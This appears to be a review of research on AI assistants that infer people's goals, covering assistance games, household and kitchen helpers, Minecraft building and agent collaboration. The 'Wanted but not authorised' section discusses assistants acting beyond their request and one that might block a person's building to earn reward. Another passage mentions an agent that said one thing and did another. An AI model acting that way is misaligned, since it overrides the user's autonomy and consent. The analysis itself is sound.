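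Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, in which the robot assumed that its demonstrator was simply collecting reward. The robot still learned more when the demonstrator chose an informative route, such as one that visited two rewarding areas instead of going to the better one and staying there. However, the best pair of policies requires the person and the robot to agree beforehand on how to teach and learn, which the researchers admit is unrealistic.

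### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose correct help saves the person 6 steps, wrong help costs 10 and waiting costs nothing. If the helper's guess is right with probability $p$, acting on it saves

$$6p - 10(1-p) = 16p - 10$$

steps on average. This is positive only when $p$ is above 10/16, so the helper should act only if it is more than 62.5% sure. In general, if correct help saves $B$ steps and wrong help costs $C$, the threshold is $C/(B+C)$.

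The helper needs more confidence before acting when nobody can undo its mistake. Carrying the wrong vegetable to the counter may waste only 10 steps, because somebody can carry it back. But if the helper chops the last tomato when the person wanted to stuff it whole, the person may have to start a different dish. A loss of 54 steps raises the confidence threshold to 90%, and a loss of 594 raises it to 99%. If no saving could make up for the loss, no level of confidence is high enough.

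After one step, the observer in the corridor was 88% sure that its partner's goal was the tomato, and after two steps it was 98% sure. It would help after the first step if the penalty for a mistake was 10, and after the second if the penalty was 54. Once the observer allowed for the possibility that its partner might be wandering, it was only 75% sure after two steps, which is enough to help when the penalty is 10 but not when it is 54.

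These thresholds assume that the helper must act now or never. Suppose instead that the person's next step will reveal the goal, and that the helper can then still save 5 steps, whichever goal it is. Acting immediately is then better only if $16p - 10$ is more than 5, which requires the helper to be about 94% sure. If instead waiting reveals nothing, and the person is holding a hot pan and loses 2 steps while the helper hesitates, the threshold falls to 50%.

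The helper may also have an action that is useful under either goal. If that action is certain to save 3 steps, the helper should choose it over acting on its best guess unless it is more than 81% sure of that guess.

### Watching a household

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) splits the problem into two stages. The helper first watches a recording of a simulated person doing a household job, such as setting the table or washing dishes. It then joins that person in a different home and tries to help them reach the same goal faster. A goal is a list of two to eight kinds of requirement, such as two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table.

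In the first stage, a trained network found 96% of the true requirements on one set of 100 new tasks, and 85% of the requirements it named were correct. A network that saw only the final scene scored 75% and 79% on these measures, while one that received the person's actions scored 99% on both.

When a competent helper guessed the goal at random, it came into conflict with the person in 40% of episodes and often undid work the person had finished. For example, a helper that guesses the glasses belong in the fridge will keep clearing the table while the person sets it.

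The recording spares the helper the decision about when to step in, because it has its estimate of the goal before the work begins. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, removed the recording in a successor called Online Watch-And-Help. Their helper works in a loop:

1. A neural network compares the home's current state with its initial state and proposes 20 goals.
2. A planner works out what the person would do over the next 15 steps under each goal.
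3. When the person does something that isn't in one of these plans, the helper drops that proposal. If none is left, or 15 steps have passed, it draws 20 new ones.
4. The helper scores every subgoal that appears in the remaining plans and goals, and starts on the best one.

The score for a subgoal $e$ is

$$V(e) = w_r\, p(e)\max(L_M - L_H,\, 0) - w_c L_H - w_m \Delta D,$$

where $p(e)$ is the share of remaining proposals that include the subgoal, $L_M$ and $L_H$ are the steps that the person and the helper would need to reach it, and $\Delta D$ is how much further it would take the home from its initial state. The first two weights are both 1. Suppose 16 of the 20 proposals include a plate on the table, and the person would need 20 steps to put one there but the helper only 6. The first two terms give $0.8 \times 14 - 6 = 5.2$. If only 6 of the 20 proposals included the plate, they would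 give $-1.8$, and the helper would do better to stay idle.

Unlike the threshold rule, this score has no separate penalty for help that turns out to be wrong. Its last term is a rough substitute that discourages the helper from rearranging the home and rewards it for putting things back. When Puig and colleagues removed that term, the helper was only slightly slower but made 11.2% more unnecessary changes.

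In one example, the person picks up two forks. The helper infers that they are setting a table for two, but it can't tell whether they mean the dining table or the coffee table, so it fetches two plates and hands them over. It also returns a spare fork when it realises that nobody needs it. Both behaviours come from scoring subgoals while several goals are still possible, rather than from rules written for these situations.

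NOPA's helper saved a simulated person more time than every alternative except an oracle that knew the person's goal. The alternatives included a helper that pursued only the most probable goal and one that looked for subgoals common to many goals without watching the person. With the oracle, the person finished in less than half the steps they would have needed alone. The ranking of the helpers stayed the same when ten people took the simulated person's place in 40 trials.

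### Keeping several goals in mind

*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to infer the person's goal. From the person's actions so far, the model lists several possible goals and gives each a probability. Training rewards it for goals that make those actions likely, for goals that are plausible in a household, and for spreading probability over more than one goal. This training does not require the true goal. A planner from NOPA then chooses how to help.

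The table shows how much faster the simulated person finished in Online Watch-And-Help. All the MindZero versions use the same small model, Qwen3-4B.

| What inferred the goal | Speedup |
|---|---|
| A random guess | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B without the training | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.7% |
| MindZero | 19.1% |
| MindZero with a single goal | 10.3% |
| MindZero without the reward for spreading probability | 5.2% |

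The helper in these tests sees only part of the home, whereas NOPA's saw all of it, so the two studies' figures aren't comparable. In the table, tracking a single goal reduced the helper's benefit by nearly half. The last row shows that listing several goals isn't enough either, because a model that puts almost all its probability on one of them too early acts as if it had only that one. The losses are large, but their exact sizes are uncertain because the figures have no error margins.

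A helper can also change plans too readily. In a simpler grid world, where a person joins two coloured blocks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no speedup. Their predictions changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked up a block before the task ended. MindZero sped up the same task by at least 23%. A helper therefore does better if it takes into account the steps it would waste by changing plans.

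### Movements and words together

People usually say something to a helper, even if they leave a lot out. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem in which a person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives". The person doesn't say how many, but the helper can infer the number from the plates.

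The AI assistant CLIPS assumes that the person has made a plan for both of them, follows their own part of it, and mentions a few of the assistant's steps. A language model estimates how likely the person would be to say what they said under each possible plan. CLIPS then uses Bayes' rule to combine this evidence with the person's movements.

Suppose the person is equally likely to want any of four gems. Their movements would have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 under the four goals, and their words 0.8, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The movements alone raise the first gem's probability to 40%, and the words alone raise it to 44%. Together they raise it to 71%, which passes the 62.5% threshold.

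Unlike the cooks in Bayesian Delegation, CLIPS doesn't count its own actions as evidence of the person's goal. An assistant that did might infer, from not having moved yet, that the person wants something that requires no help.

For each action it could take, CLIPS calculates the expected cost of then reaching each possible goal, and averages these costs weighted by each goal's probability. It chooses the action with the lowest average. This extends the threshold rule to any number of goals and actions. When a person asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it chooses the door that leads to both gems the person might want.

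The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a puzzle called Doors, Keys and Gems, where the assistant fetches coloured keys or opens doors so a person can reach one of four gems. They also asked 100 people to judge what the person in the puzzle wanted and how the assistant should help.

| | Probability given to the true goal | Chosen help that was right | Plan length relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
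| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 1.68 |
| Literal reading, efficient route | – | 65% | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | – |
| People | 0.67 | 83% | – |

Guessing among four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so watching the person's movements added little by itself, but it added a lot when combined with their words. The pattern was similar in 25 household problems, where the probability of the true goal was 0.63 with words and actions together, 0.37 with words alone and 0.25 with actions alone.

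CLIPS had some advantages it wouldn't have in a real home. The simulated person generally followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes, and CLIPS could check every possible goal. But its inferences closely matched the average human judgments, with correlations of 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for the choice of help. This suggests that its assumptions about how people act and speak are reasonable for problems of this kind.

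### Can language models fill in the gaps?

Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, adapted the same puzzles to test whether ordinary language models can make these inferences without the Bayesian method. They wrote 20 scenarios: eight with clear instructions, six with incomplete instructions and six with ambiguous ones. In each, a simulated person walks somewhere and says something like "Can you get the red key?" The assistant has to say which gem the person wants and list the steps both should take.

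Fifty-two students did ten scenarios each. They read the rules and two worked problems, and the models received the same material in a short prompt. A longer prompt gave the models seven worked examples with the reasoning spelled out, plus extra rules, including one to infer the desired gem even when the instruction was unclear.

| | Right gem, short prompt | Right gem, long prompt | Best plan, short prompt | Best plan, long prompt |
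|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| People (two worked problems) | 80% | – | 71% | – |

Saad and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, when given the long prompt, performed about as well as people. That is accurate, but the long prompt gave the models more than three times as many examples as people had. With the same material, people identified the right gem more often than all three models, although the difference from DeepSeek-R1 narrowly missed statistical significance. Each model also gave only 20 answers per prompt, so GPT-4o's 85% is 17 right answers, which is too few to show that it did better than people. All three models are much less capable than today's best, and newer ones may not need the extra examples.

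The models' typical mistake was to treat the instruction as the whole job. When asked to unlock a red door, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with the short prompt often unlocked only that door, although a blue door also stood between the person and the gem. Human participants made mistakes too, and in their hardest scenario only 56% found the right gem. In that scenario, the person they were helping asked for a red key while walking towards a blue one, and some participants tried to fetch a red key locked behind a blue door when another red key was within reach.

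### A house that only one builder can see

All of these helpers choose from fairly short lists of goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces an assistance game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the block-building game Minecraft, but only the person sees the plan. Each time either of them places or removes a block, they gain 1 point if the change is correct and lose 1 if it is incorrect.

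An ordinary reinforcement learning method failed. Early in training, almost every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Waiting is the right choice while the assistant knows nothing about the goal, but if it always waits, it never learns when building would be better.

AssistanceZero avoids this by learning to predict separately from learning to act. Its neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant then simulates many possible continuations, scores them with those predictions and picks an action. A simulated person working alone completed 71% of the house with 200 placing and breaking actions. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 80% and the person needed 158 actions, because the assistant built about a quarter of the house. The best version of the ordinary method saved the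 person 9 actions.

The researchers trained such assistants with a simulated person, and a simulation that misrepresented people's habits could make the assistant much worse. They tried eight models of human behaviour. Two pursued the goal almost perfectly and finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, when real people had finished 25%. Assistants trained with these efficient builders did worst when tested with the other models. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation of real players with planning and built at about the same speed as people. The imitation used recordings of only 18 building sessions by five people, so a modest amount of human data was enough to avoid the worst errors.

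Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human player. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Mistakes are easy to correct in this setting because removing a misplaced block takes one action, and the assistant can learn something about the plan from the removal.

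People differ in ability as well as in habits. *Smart Help* (2024) points out that Watch-And-Help and NOPA assume that the person and the helper can do the same things, and it describes a helper that estimates the person's capabilities along with their goal. Someone who can't bend down will leave plates on the bottom shelf even if they need them. A helper that assumes the person can reach that shelf may infer that they don't want the plates, and so fail to bring them.

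### When the real goal isn't on the list

A helper can be confident and wrong when the true goal isn't on its list, like the observer that mistook a wandering partner for one with a goal. A confidence threshold then gives little protection. For example, a helper that considers only setting the table and loading the dishwasher may start laying out forks for someone who is packing the kitchen to move house.

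Suppose the helper is 88% sure of the person's goal. If there is a 30% chance that the real goal is not among those the helper considered, and the person's actions so far haven't changed that chance, the probability that the helper is right is $0.7 \times 0.88$, or about 62%. That is just below the threshold for the least serious kind of mistake in the earlier example.

CLIPS checks every goal on a fixed list, which, according to its paper, stops working when there are too many goals. NOPA generates new guesses when the person's behaviour has ruled out all the old ones, but the network that generates them was trained on only five kinds of household task. If every guess has been ruled out, the helper doesn't understand what is going on, so waiting or undoing its last action would be safer than acting on 20 new guesses from the same network.

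MindZero's language model can propose goals that nobody listed in advance. Its proposals need some limit, because a "goal" that includes every object in the house would explain almost anything the person did. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a second language model to penalize implausible goals, such as putting an apple in the dishwasher. This raised the speedup from 17.0% to 19.1%. It also makes the helper slow to recognize an unusual goal, even when the person shows it clearly.

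AssistanceZero can represent any house because it predicts each block separately. It can still be badly wrong about a house unlike those it trained on, but the person can correct it before it finishes the wrong building.

### Wanted but not authorised

In many of Saad and colleagues' scenarios, the right answer is to do more than the person asked. A person who requests one red key may need two, and an assistant that brings both gets full marks. This is harmless in a puzzle where the keys belong to nobody. But suppose someone asks an assistant for the date of a dental appointment, and the assistant correctly infers that they want to move it, then phones the dentist and does so. The person asked only for the date, and may have meant to check with their family before moving the appointment.

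Better inference doesn't solve this problem, because the agent's inference was already right. The assistance game doesn't solve it by itself either. If $\theta$ describes only the outcome the person wants, the agent earns the same reward for moving the appointment whether or not the person agreed to it.

A designer could add a penalty of $k$ steps for acting without permission, which applies whether the guess is right or wrong. The expected benefit in the earlier example becomes $16p - 10 - k$, and the threshold becomes $(10+k)/16$. With $k = 3$, the helper has to be more than 81% sure. With $k = 6$ or more, even certainty isn't enough, because the penalty is at least as large as the number of steps the help saves. But people rarely state $k$ either, and it varies from one action to the next. Most people would welcome an extra fork much more than an unexpected phone call. For actions that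 spend money, speak for the person or can't be reversed, a fixed rule that requires their agreement is probably more dependable than another estimate.

Zhang and colleagues warn that mistaken inferences could lead to inappropriate help and reduce people's autonomy, and they call for user consent. These experiments measured steps, blocks, or how often the helper identified the goal and chose the right action, but not whether it had permission, so a helper that always took over could score well. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding their assistant only for its own blocks, and they warn that such an assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

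Leaving the last step to the person is often a good compromise. NOPA's helper brought the plates and let the person choose the table. The assistant with the dental appointment could likewise find the free times and let the person book one, which would save them most of the effort without making the decision for them.

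## Do people perform better with an agent that infers their intentions?

A helper that fetches forks or keys has to find out what the person wants. In many teams, both members already know the task, but the person hasn't said how they will do it: which order they will take next, which way they will walk round the counter, or which jobs they would rather leave to somebody else. An agent could infer these intentions and choose its own work to fit. In the most direct trial with people so far, doing so did not raise scores, although participants reported feeling better understood.

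### A kitchen with inference switched on and off

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) paired people with a language-model agent whose intent inference the researchers could switch on and off. The person and the agent make burgers to order in a ring-shaped kitchen with narrow aisles. A lettuce burger earns 15 points, a beef burger 20, and a burger with both 25, while a missed order or a wrong dish deducts 10. Cooked beef catches fire if nobody takes it off the pan in time. All three burgers need bread, so picking some up doesn't reveal which order a cook is working on. But both cooks can see the whole kitchen, including each other's position and what the other is carrying.

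The agent runs on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that is far weaker than today's models. It is too slow to choose every step, so hand-written rules control the agent. By default, these rules prioritize the order with the least time left. Every 25 time steps, the model can override them, for example by putting another order first.

Every 75 steps, the inference module gives the model the history of the game and prompts it to write a note of under 100 words on the person's habits, such as which orders and jobs they prefer, and on how the agent should adjust. The agent's later prompts include this note. With inference switched off, the model doesn't write the note, but it still receives the recent history of the game, including the person's moves. The trial therefore compares an agent instructed to interpret its partner with one that has much of the same evidence but no such instruction.

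The researchers recruited 80 people from a university and excluded 12 who had missing data or hardly took part. The remaining 68 were in four groups that differed in who could send messages: both partners, only the person, only the agent, or neither. People chose from ready-made messages, such as a request for a plate, and the agent wrote its own in fewer than ten words. Each person played three games of 500 steps with each version of the agent. They knew there were two versions, marked by colour, but not how the versions differed.

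### An uncertain gain with a fixed partner

Before the trial, Zhang and colleagues tested the module with an artificial partner that followed fixed rules. Over ten games each, the team averaged 136 points with inference and 115.5 without. The researchers call this a significant improvement, but the standard deviations they report, 25.77 and 30.04, don't support that. The standard error of the difference is

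$$\sqrt{\frac{25.77^2}{10}+\frac{30.04^2}{10}} \approx 12.5,$$

which gives $t = 20.5/12.5 \approx 1.6$. If the module had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in eight. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 47. The module may well have helped with this partner, but ten games per version aren't enough to establish it.

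### No gain with people

The scores below are averages of each person's best result out of three games. The ratings, from 1 to 5, measure how strongly people agreed that the agent understood them. Each cell gives the figure without inference first, then the figure with it.

| Who could send messages | People | Score | "Understands me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18 | 177.2 → 180.8 | 3.44 → 3.83 |
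| Only the person | 17 | 175.6 → 168.5 | 4.00 → 3.59 |
| Only the agent | 17 | 168.5 → 169.7 | 3.47 → 3.59 |
| Both | 16 | 163.8 → 165.0 | 3.75 → 3.94 |

Inference made no significant difference to the score in any group. Across all 68 people, the average change was −0.2 points. Zhang and colleagues don't report how closely each person's two scores were related. If they were unrelated, the standard error of the average change would be about 4.3 points, and it would be smaller if good players did well with both agents. An average gain of more than about 8 points is therefore unlikely, which is roughly half the points for a lettuce burger and well below the 20.5 points in the test with the fixed partner.

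The agent's share of the work on the burgers that the team delivered rose by about 2 percentage points, a statistically significant but very small difference.

Teams that couldn't exchange messages scored highest, and teams that could send messages in both directions scored lowest. Nearly everyone who could send messages sent fewer than one per game on average. Participants said sending messages added to their workload and that they had trouble paying attention to the agent's messages while playing. Some also noticed that the agent announced one thing and did another.

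### Possible reasons for the missing gain

The fixed partner never changed its behaviour, so only the agent could adjust. Participants, however, reported watching the agent's actions, working out what it intended and changing their own plans to fit. If the person is already adjusting to the agent, the agent gains less by adjusting to the person, and sometimes their adjustments may conflict. Mu and colleagues' pairs of equally deep reasoners had this problem, and an agent that models a person who is modelling it could have it too.

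The module may also be too slow to detect a plan in progress. It runs only about six times per game, first at step 75, so the agent plays the first 15% of the game without a note. The agent can't learn from a note about someone's general habits that they have just picked up bread for the beef burger.

Even an accurate note may not help much. In an example from the paper, the model writes that the person seems to favour the most urgent orders and to prepare ingredients first, especially bread, and that the agent should align its actions with this. But the agent's built-in rules already send it to the most urgent order. Following the advice could lead both cooks to make the same burger.

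Using each person's best score could hide some of the benefit of inference. Zhang and colleagues chose it to limit the influence of unusually low scores while people were still learning, but inference might help by preventing bad games. Someone who scores 110, 140 and 180 with one agent and 165, 170 and 180 with the other has the same best score with both. The researchers also write that inference reduced failures such as missed orders, but give no figure.

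Using the best of three scores probably doesn't explain the whole result, though. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. For the fixed partner, that would be about 158 points with inference and 141 without. The gap would shrink only from 20.5 to 17 points, so a gain of that size should still have been visible with people.

Finally, inferring intentions is less useful when everyone can see the whole kitchen. The 66 people who scored higher with PIP played a game with a narrow view, although their trial didn't isolate inference. A current model could also write better and more frequent notes. The burger trial is good evidence that this module didn't raise people's scores, but weaker evidence about inference in general.

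### Feeling understood

Zhang and colleagues report that people in every group felt better understood when inference was on, with an effect size of $d = 0.34$, about a third of a standard deviation. The ratings in the table don't match this. The rating fell in the group where only the person could send messages, and the average rise across all 68 people is less than 0.1 points, too small for an effect of that size. If that group's two ratings were accidentally swapped, the average rise would be 0.28 points, which fits the reported effect much better. As published, the result is less secure than the abstract suggests.

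Other ratings didn't rise with this one. When inference was off, people in three of the four groups agreed more strongly that they and the agent were working towards the same goal.

When people explained how they judged whether the agent understood them, they mostly mentioned whether it complemented their work and avoided repeating it. Those who could send messages also considered whether it did what they asked. Most people named the same agent when asked which one understood them better, which they understood better, which they worked better with, and which they preferred. The rating for understanding may therefore partly measure how much people liked the agent overall.

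Attig and colleagues developed two questionnaires to measure such impressions more systematically. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner's behaviour, such as whether it made its goals clear. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the person's own contribution. In one of their studies, 94 students played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, an agent with rules derived from human play, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

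The students rated these partners' cooperativity at an average of 4.1, 3.7 and 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 6. They learned whether the partner was human before filling in the questionnaires, so some of the difference between the person and the agents could reflect attitudes to machines. Such attitudes can't easily explain the much larger difference between the two agents.

The students rated their own contribution about the same with each partner, at 4.5, 4.7 and 4.6. With the least cooperative partner, those who rated the partner less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher. The game leaves little room to be uncooperative, so the students may have tried equally hard with every partner. Even so, people's ratings of their own teamwork are a poor measure of how well the team worked together.

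The relationship between these ratings and objective performance is still unknown. Attig and colleagues recommend comparing the scales with measures such as scores and error rates. The two will probably differ, because a score counts what the team delivered, while a rating can also reflect how predictable the partner was and what the person had hoped for. Someone who constantly moves out of a clumsy agent's way may earn as many points as someone whose agent moves out of theirs, so the score would not show how the second person benefited.

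### Improvements that people don't notice

Conversely, an agent sometimes does better on a test without people noticing. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two prompts and two kinds of training meant to improve a language model's theory of mind. In simulated mental health conversations, each prompt raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.37 to 7.58, a small but statistically significant gain.

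They then asked 100 people to have a three-round conversation about a personal problem, such as academic pressure. In each round, people ranked anonymous replies from the original model and its modified versions. The original GPT-4o ranked 2.53 on average and its best variant 2.43, where 1 is best and random ranking would give 2.5. The differences were not significant for GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024. However, each round continued from the person's favourite reply, so most people probably never spent a whole conversation with one version. This would have made it hard to detect any benefit that builds up as a model learns about someone. Emotional support is also a different test from dividing up work in a kitchen.

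Gong and colleagues used simulated users to test the methods on tasks with a definite goal, such as maths, coding and editing, and found no significant improvement from any of them. Training aimed directly at collaboration worked better in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026). The assistant drafts a reply, predicts how the user will respond, and revises the draft if it predicts dissatisfaction. During training, it learns from the user's actual responses.

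On maths problems, this assistant reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 74.1% for one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. With the reward unchanged, training on predictions also meant that the user had to write 8% fewer replies in coding and 17% fewer in writing. Here too the user was simulated, by a larger model from the same Qwen3 family as the assistant. Such a user may be easier to predict than a person, and these results don't show whether people would find the assistant better to work with.

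### Anticipating what the person will infer

*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) found that teams of one person and one agent scored significantly higher ($p < 0.0001$) when the agent had trained with a model of both how people behave and what they believe the agent intends, rather than a model of behavior alone. The person and the agent each moved around their own environment and earned points only if both reached the same goal in time, either the red star or the green triangle. The researchers recruited 300 online workers for the experiment.

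This task suits that kind of inference because the person has to guess the agent's goal, and an agent that can anticipate the guess can avoid ambiguous moves. The agent in the burger kitchen looked for patterns in the person's behaviour, but its instructions didn't tell it to consider what its own movements would lead the person to expect. That may partly explain the different results, although the tasks and agents differ in many other ways.

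### When the person is better at modelling others

People's own ability to model a partner may matter too. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, examined data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without help from a language model. They used item response theory, a method that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of problems together. In its simplest form, a person with ability $\theta$ solves a problem of difficulty $b$ with probability

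$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

Riedl and Weidmann distinguish two abilities for each person, one for solving problems alone and one for solving them with AI. In their model, a person has a 50% chance of solving a problem when the relevant ability equals the problem's difficulty, and a 73% chance when that ability is one unit higher.

GPT-4o improved people's performance by 29 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B improved it by 23. People with better theory of mind did better with AI, but not when they worked alone. General intelligence is an unlikely explanation, because it should help in both cases. The quality of the AI's replies also varied with how much a person was taking the AI's perspective at that moment, which a fixed trait can't explain.

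These results are correlations. Someone who understands a particular problem well might both explain it more considerately and get a better reply. Researchers could test the cause directly by randomly assigning some people to practise working out what the model knows.

In a chat, someone with this skill might realise that the model doesn't have the previous page of a document and paste it in. The burger cooks hardly sent any messages, so they had little opportunity to use the skill this way.

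The gains of 23 and 29 points measure the value of having an AI partner, not the value of that partner inferring people's intentions. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration, found that the best predictor of whether AI improves people's performance is whether the AI or the person does better alone. People working with AI clearly outperformed people working alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, but not when the person was. Gains were also larger when the person and the AI handled different sub-tasks. Inference could therefore raise a team's score by helping an agent find the jobs its partner is leaving undone, but in the burger kitchen it barely changed who did what.

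## When is it better to ask or tell than to infer?

An agent that is unsure what its partner intends can ask, and if its own intention may be unclear, it can announce it or move in a way that shows it. The cooks in the burger trial hardly used their messages and found them extra work. Asking is worthwhile when the answer could change what the agent does and a mistake would do more harm than the interruption. Telling is most useful when the partner cannot work something out for itself. Language-model agents send each other many messages but have so far gained surprisingly little from them.

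### What an answer is worth

The value of asking is the result the agent can expect with the answer, minus the result it can expect without it. The helper that saves a person 6 steps with a correct guess and costs them 10 with a wrong one saves $16p - 10$ steps on average by acting on a guess that is right with probability $p$. A free and truthful answer guarantees the full 6 steps, so

$$\text{value of asking} = 6 - (16p - 10) = 16(1-p).$$

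A helper that is 80% sure gains 3.2 steps from asking, and one that is 98% sure gains only 0.32. The formula doesn't apply below the 62.5% threshold for helping, because there a helper that couldn't ask would do better to wait. Below that threshold, asking gains the full 6 steps, however unsure the helper is.

The formula leaves out the time a question takes. If the person has to stop working and think about what the helper means, they might lose 4 steps, and the helper that is 80% sure should then act on its guess. An answer can also arrive too late to be useful. But some answers stay useful for a long time. If someone says they never eat onions, the helper doesn't need to ask again at later meals.

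When the penalty for a wrong guess is large, asking is worthwhile even for a helper that is nearly certain. If the penalty is 594 steps, the value of asking is $600(1-p)$ steps once the helper is sure enough to act, where $p$ is its certainty. At 99.5% certainty, asking gains 3 steps, about as much as the helper with the smaller penalty gains at 80%.

Answers can be ambiguous too. Suppose there are two possible goals, and the helper misunderstands one answer in ten. If it starts out 80% sure of one goal, the answer will seem to confirm its guess 74% of the time, which makes it 97% sure. Otherwise the answer will seem to contradict its guess, which makes it 69% sure of the other goal. Acting on the answer saves 4.4 steps on average, compared with 2.8 without asking. Asking therefore saves an extra 1.6 steps, half the 3.2 it would save if the helper always understood the answer.

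For the helper that starts out 98% sure of its guess, asking the same question has no value, because no answer would change what it does. Even if the answer seems to contradict the guess, a misunderstanding is the more likely explanation, and the guess is still 84% likely to be right.

### Do models notice that they should ask?

To use this calculation, an agent has to notice that it is unsure. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from real software problem reports and gave the shortened versions to coding agents. Some agents had to guess what was missing, while others could question a simulated user who had the full report. The agents that could ask performed significantly better, but the models had trouble telling complete requests from incomplete ones, so they couldn't reliably judge when to ask.

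Choosing the right question is a separate difficulty. In *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang gave models problems that each lacked exactly one fact and had them pick the question that would supply it. Leading models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40–50% of the time on logic and planning problems. Models that could solve the complete version of a problem sometimes couldn't identify what was missing from the incomplete one. Both studies used models now well behind the best, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

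### Showing an intention through movement

A robot can also make its intention easier to infer. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two properties. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. They score legibility as

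$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{0\to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt},$$

where $G^*$ is the true goal, $\xi_{0\to t}$ is the part of the movement that the observer has seen by time $t$, and $T$ is the movement's total duration. The weight $f(t)$ is larger near the start, so a movement scores higher if it reveals the goal early. The probability comes from inverse planning, which means that the robot is planning around the inference it expects its observer to make.

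An agent can sometimes make its goal more legible without taking a longer route. Suppose a cook can step forwards or sideways, the tomato is four steps ahead and two to the left, and the lettuce is four ahead and two to the right. Every direct route to the tomato takes six steps. If the cook walks forwards first, a watching partner still gives each vegetable a probability of 50% after four steps. If the cook steps left first, the softmax observer from the corridor example is 88% sure of the tomato after one step.

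More often, the robot has to give up some efficiency. If a tomato and a lettuce are side by side on a shelf and the robot reaches straight for the tomato, its partner can't tell until the last moment which one it will pick up. If the robot first swings its hand out toward the tomato's side, the hand takes a longer path but shows its target sooner. This is worthwhile if the partner saves more time than the robot loses. But if the hand swings out too far, it no longer looks as if it is reaching for the shelf.

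Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) found in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* that people and a robot worked together more fluently when the robot's motion was legible than when it was merely predictable. But movement can convey only some intentions. For example, it can show which vegetable a cook is reaching for, but not how thickly the cook plans to slice it.

### Two programmers, one codebase

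Programmers who share code face that limitation, since most of what they intend is invisible until they have written it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. Each task has two compatible features that usually require changes to the same code. Two agents each receive one feature and a separate copy of the code. They can't see each other's work, but they can send messages, which appear automatically in the partner's next prompt. Afterwards the researchers merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. For comparison, they also have a single agent write both features.

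| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% |

Across all five models, pairs completed 46% fewer tasks than single agents (558 versus 1,039). The paper also gives a loss of 41% after accounting for differences in difficulty, and its abstract gives an average loss of 30%.

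Splitting up a job makes it harder for anyone, so it is fairer to compare agents with people working under the same constraints. Khatua and colleagues added this comparison in a later version of the paper. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents solved three. Weak programming doesn't explain the agents' failures. Even on tasks where each agent was able to write its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time.

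### Why the messages didn't help

Up to a fifth of the agents' actions were messages, but agents succeeded about as often without messaging (17.6% on average) as with it (17.1%). Messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines. With GPT-5 and a standard merging tool, 20% of pairs succeeded when they could talk and 14% when they couldn't. This difference disappeared once the researchers used further tools to resolve conflicting edits, which suggests that the messages had mostly solved a problem that software could solve.

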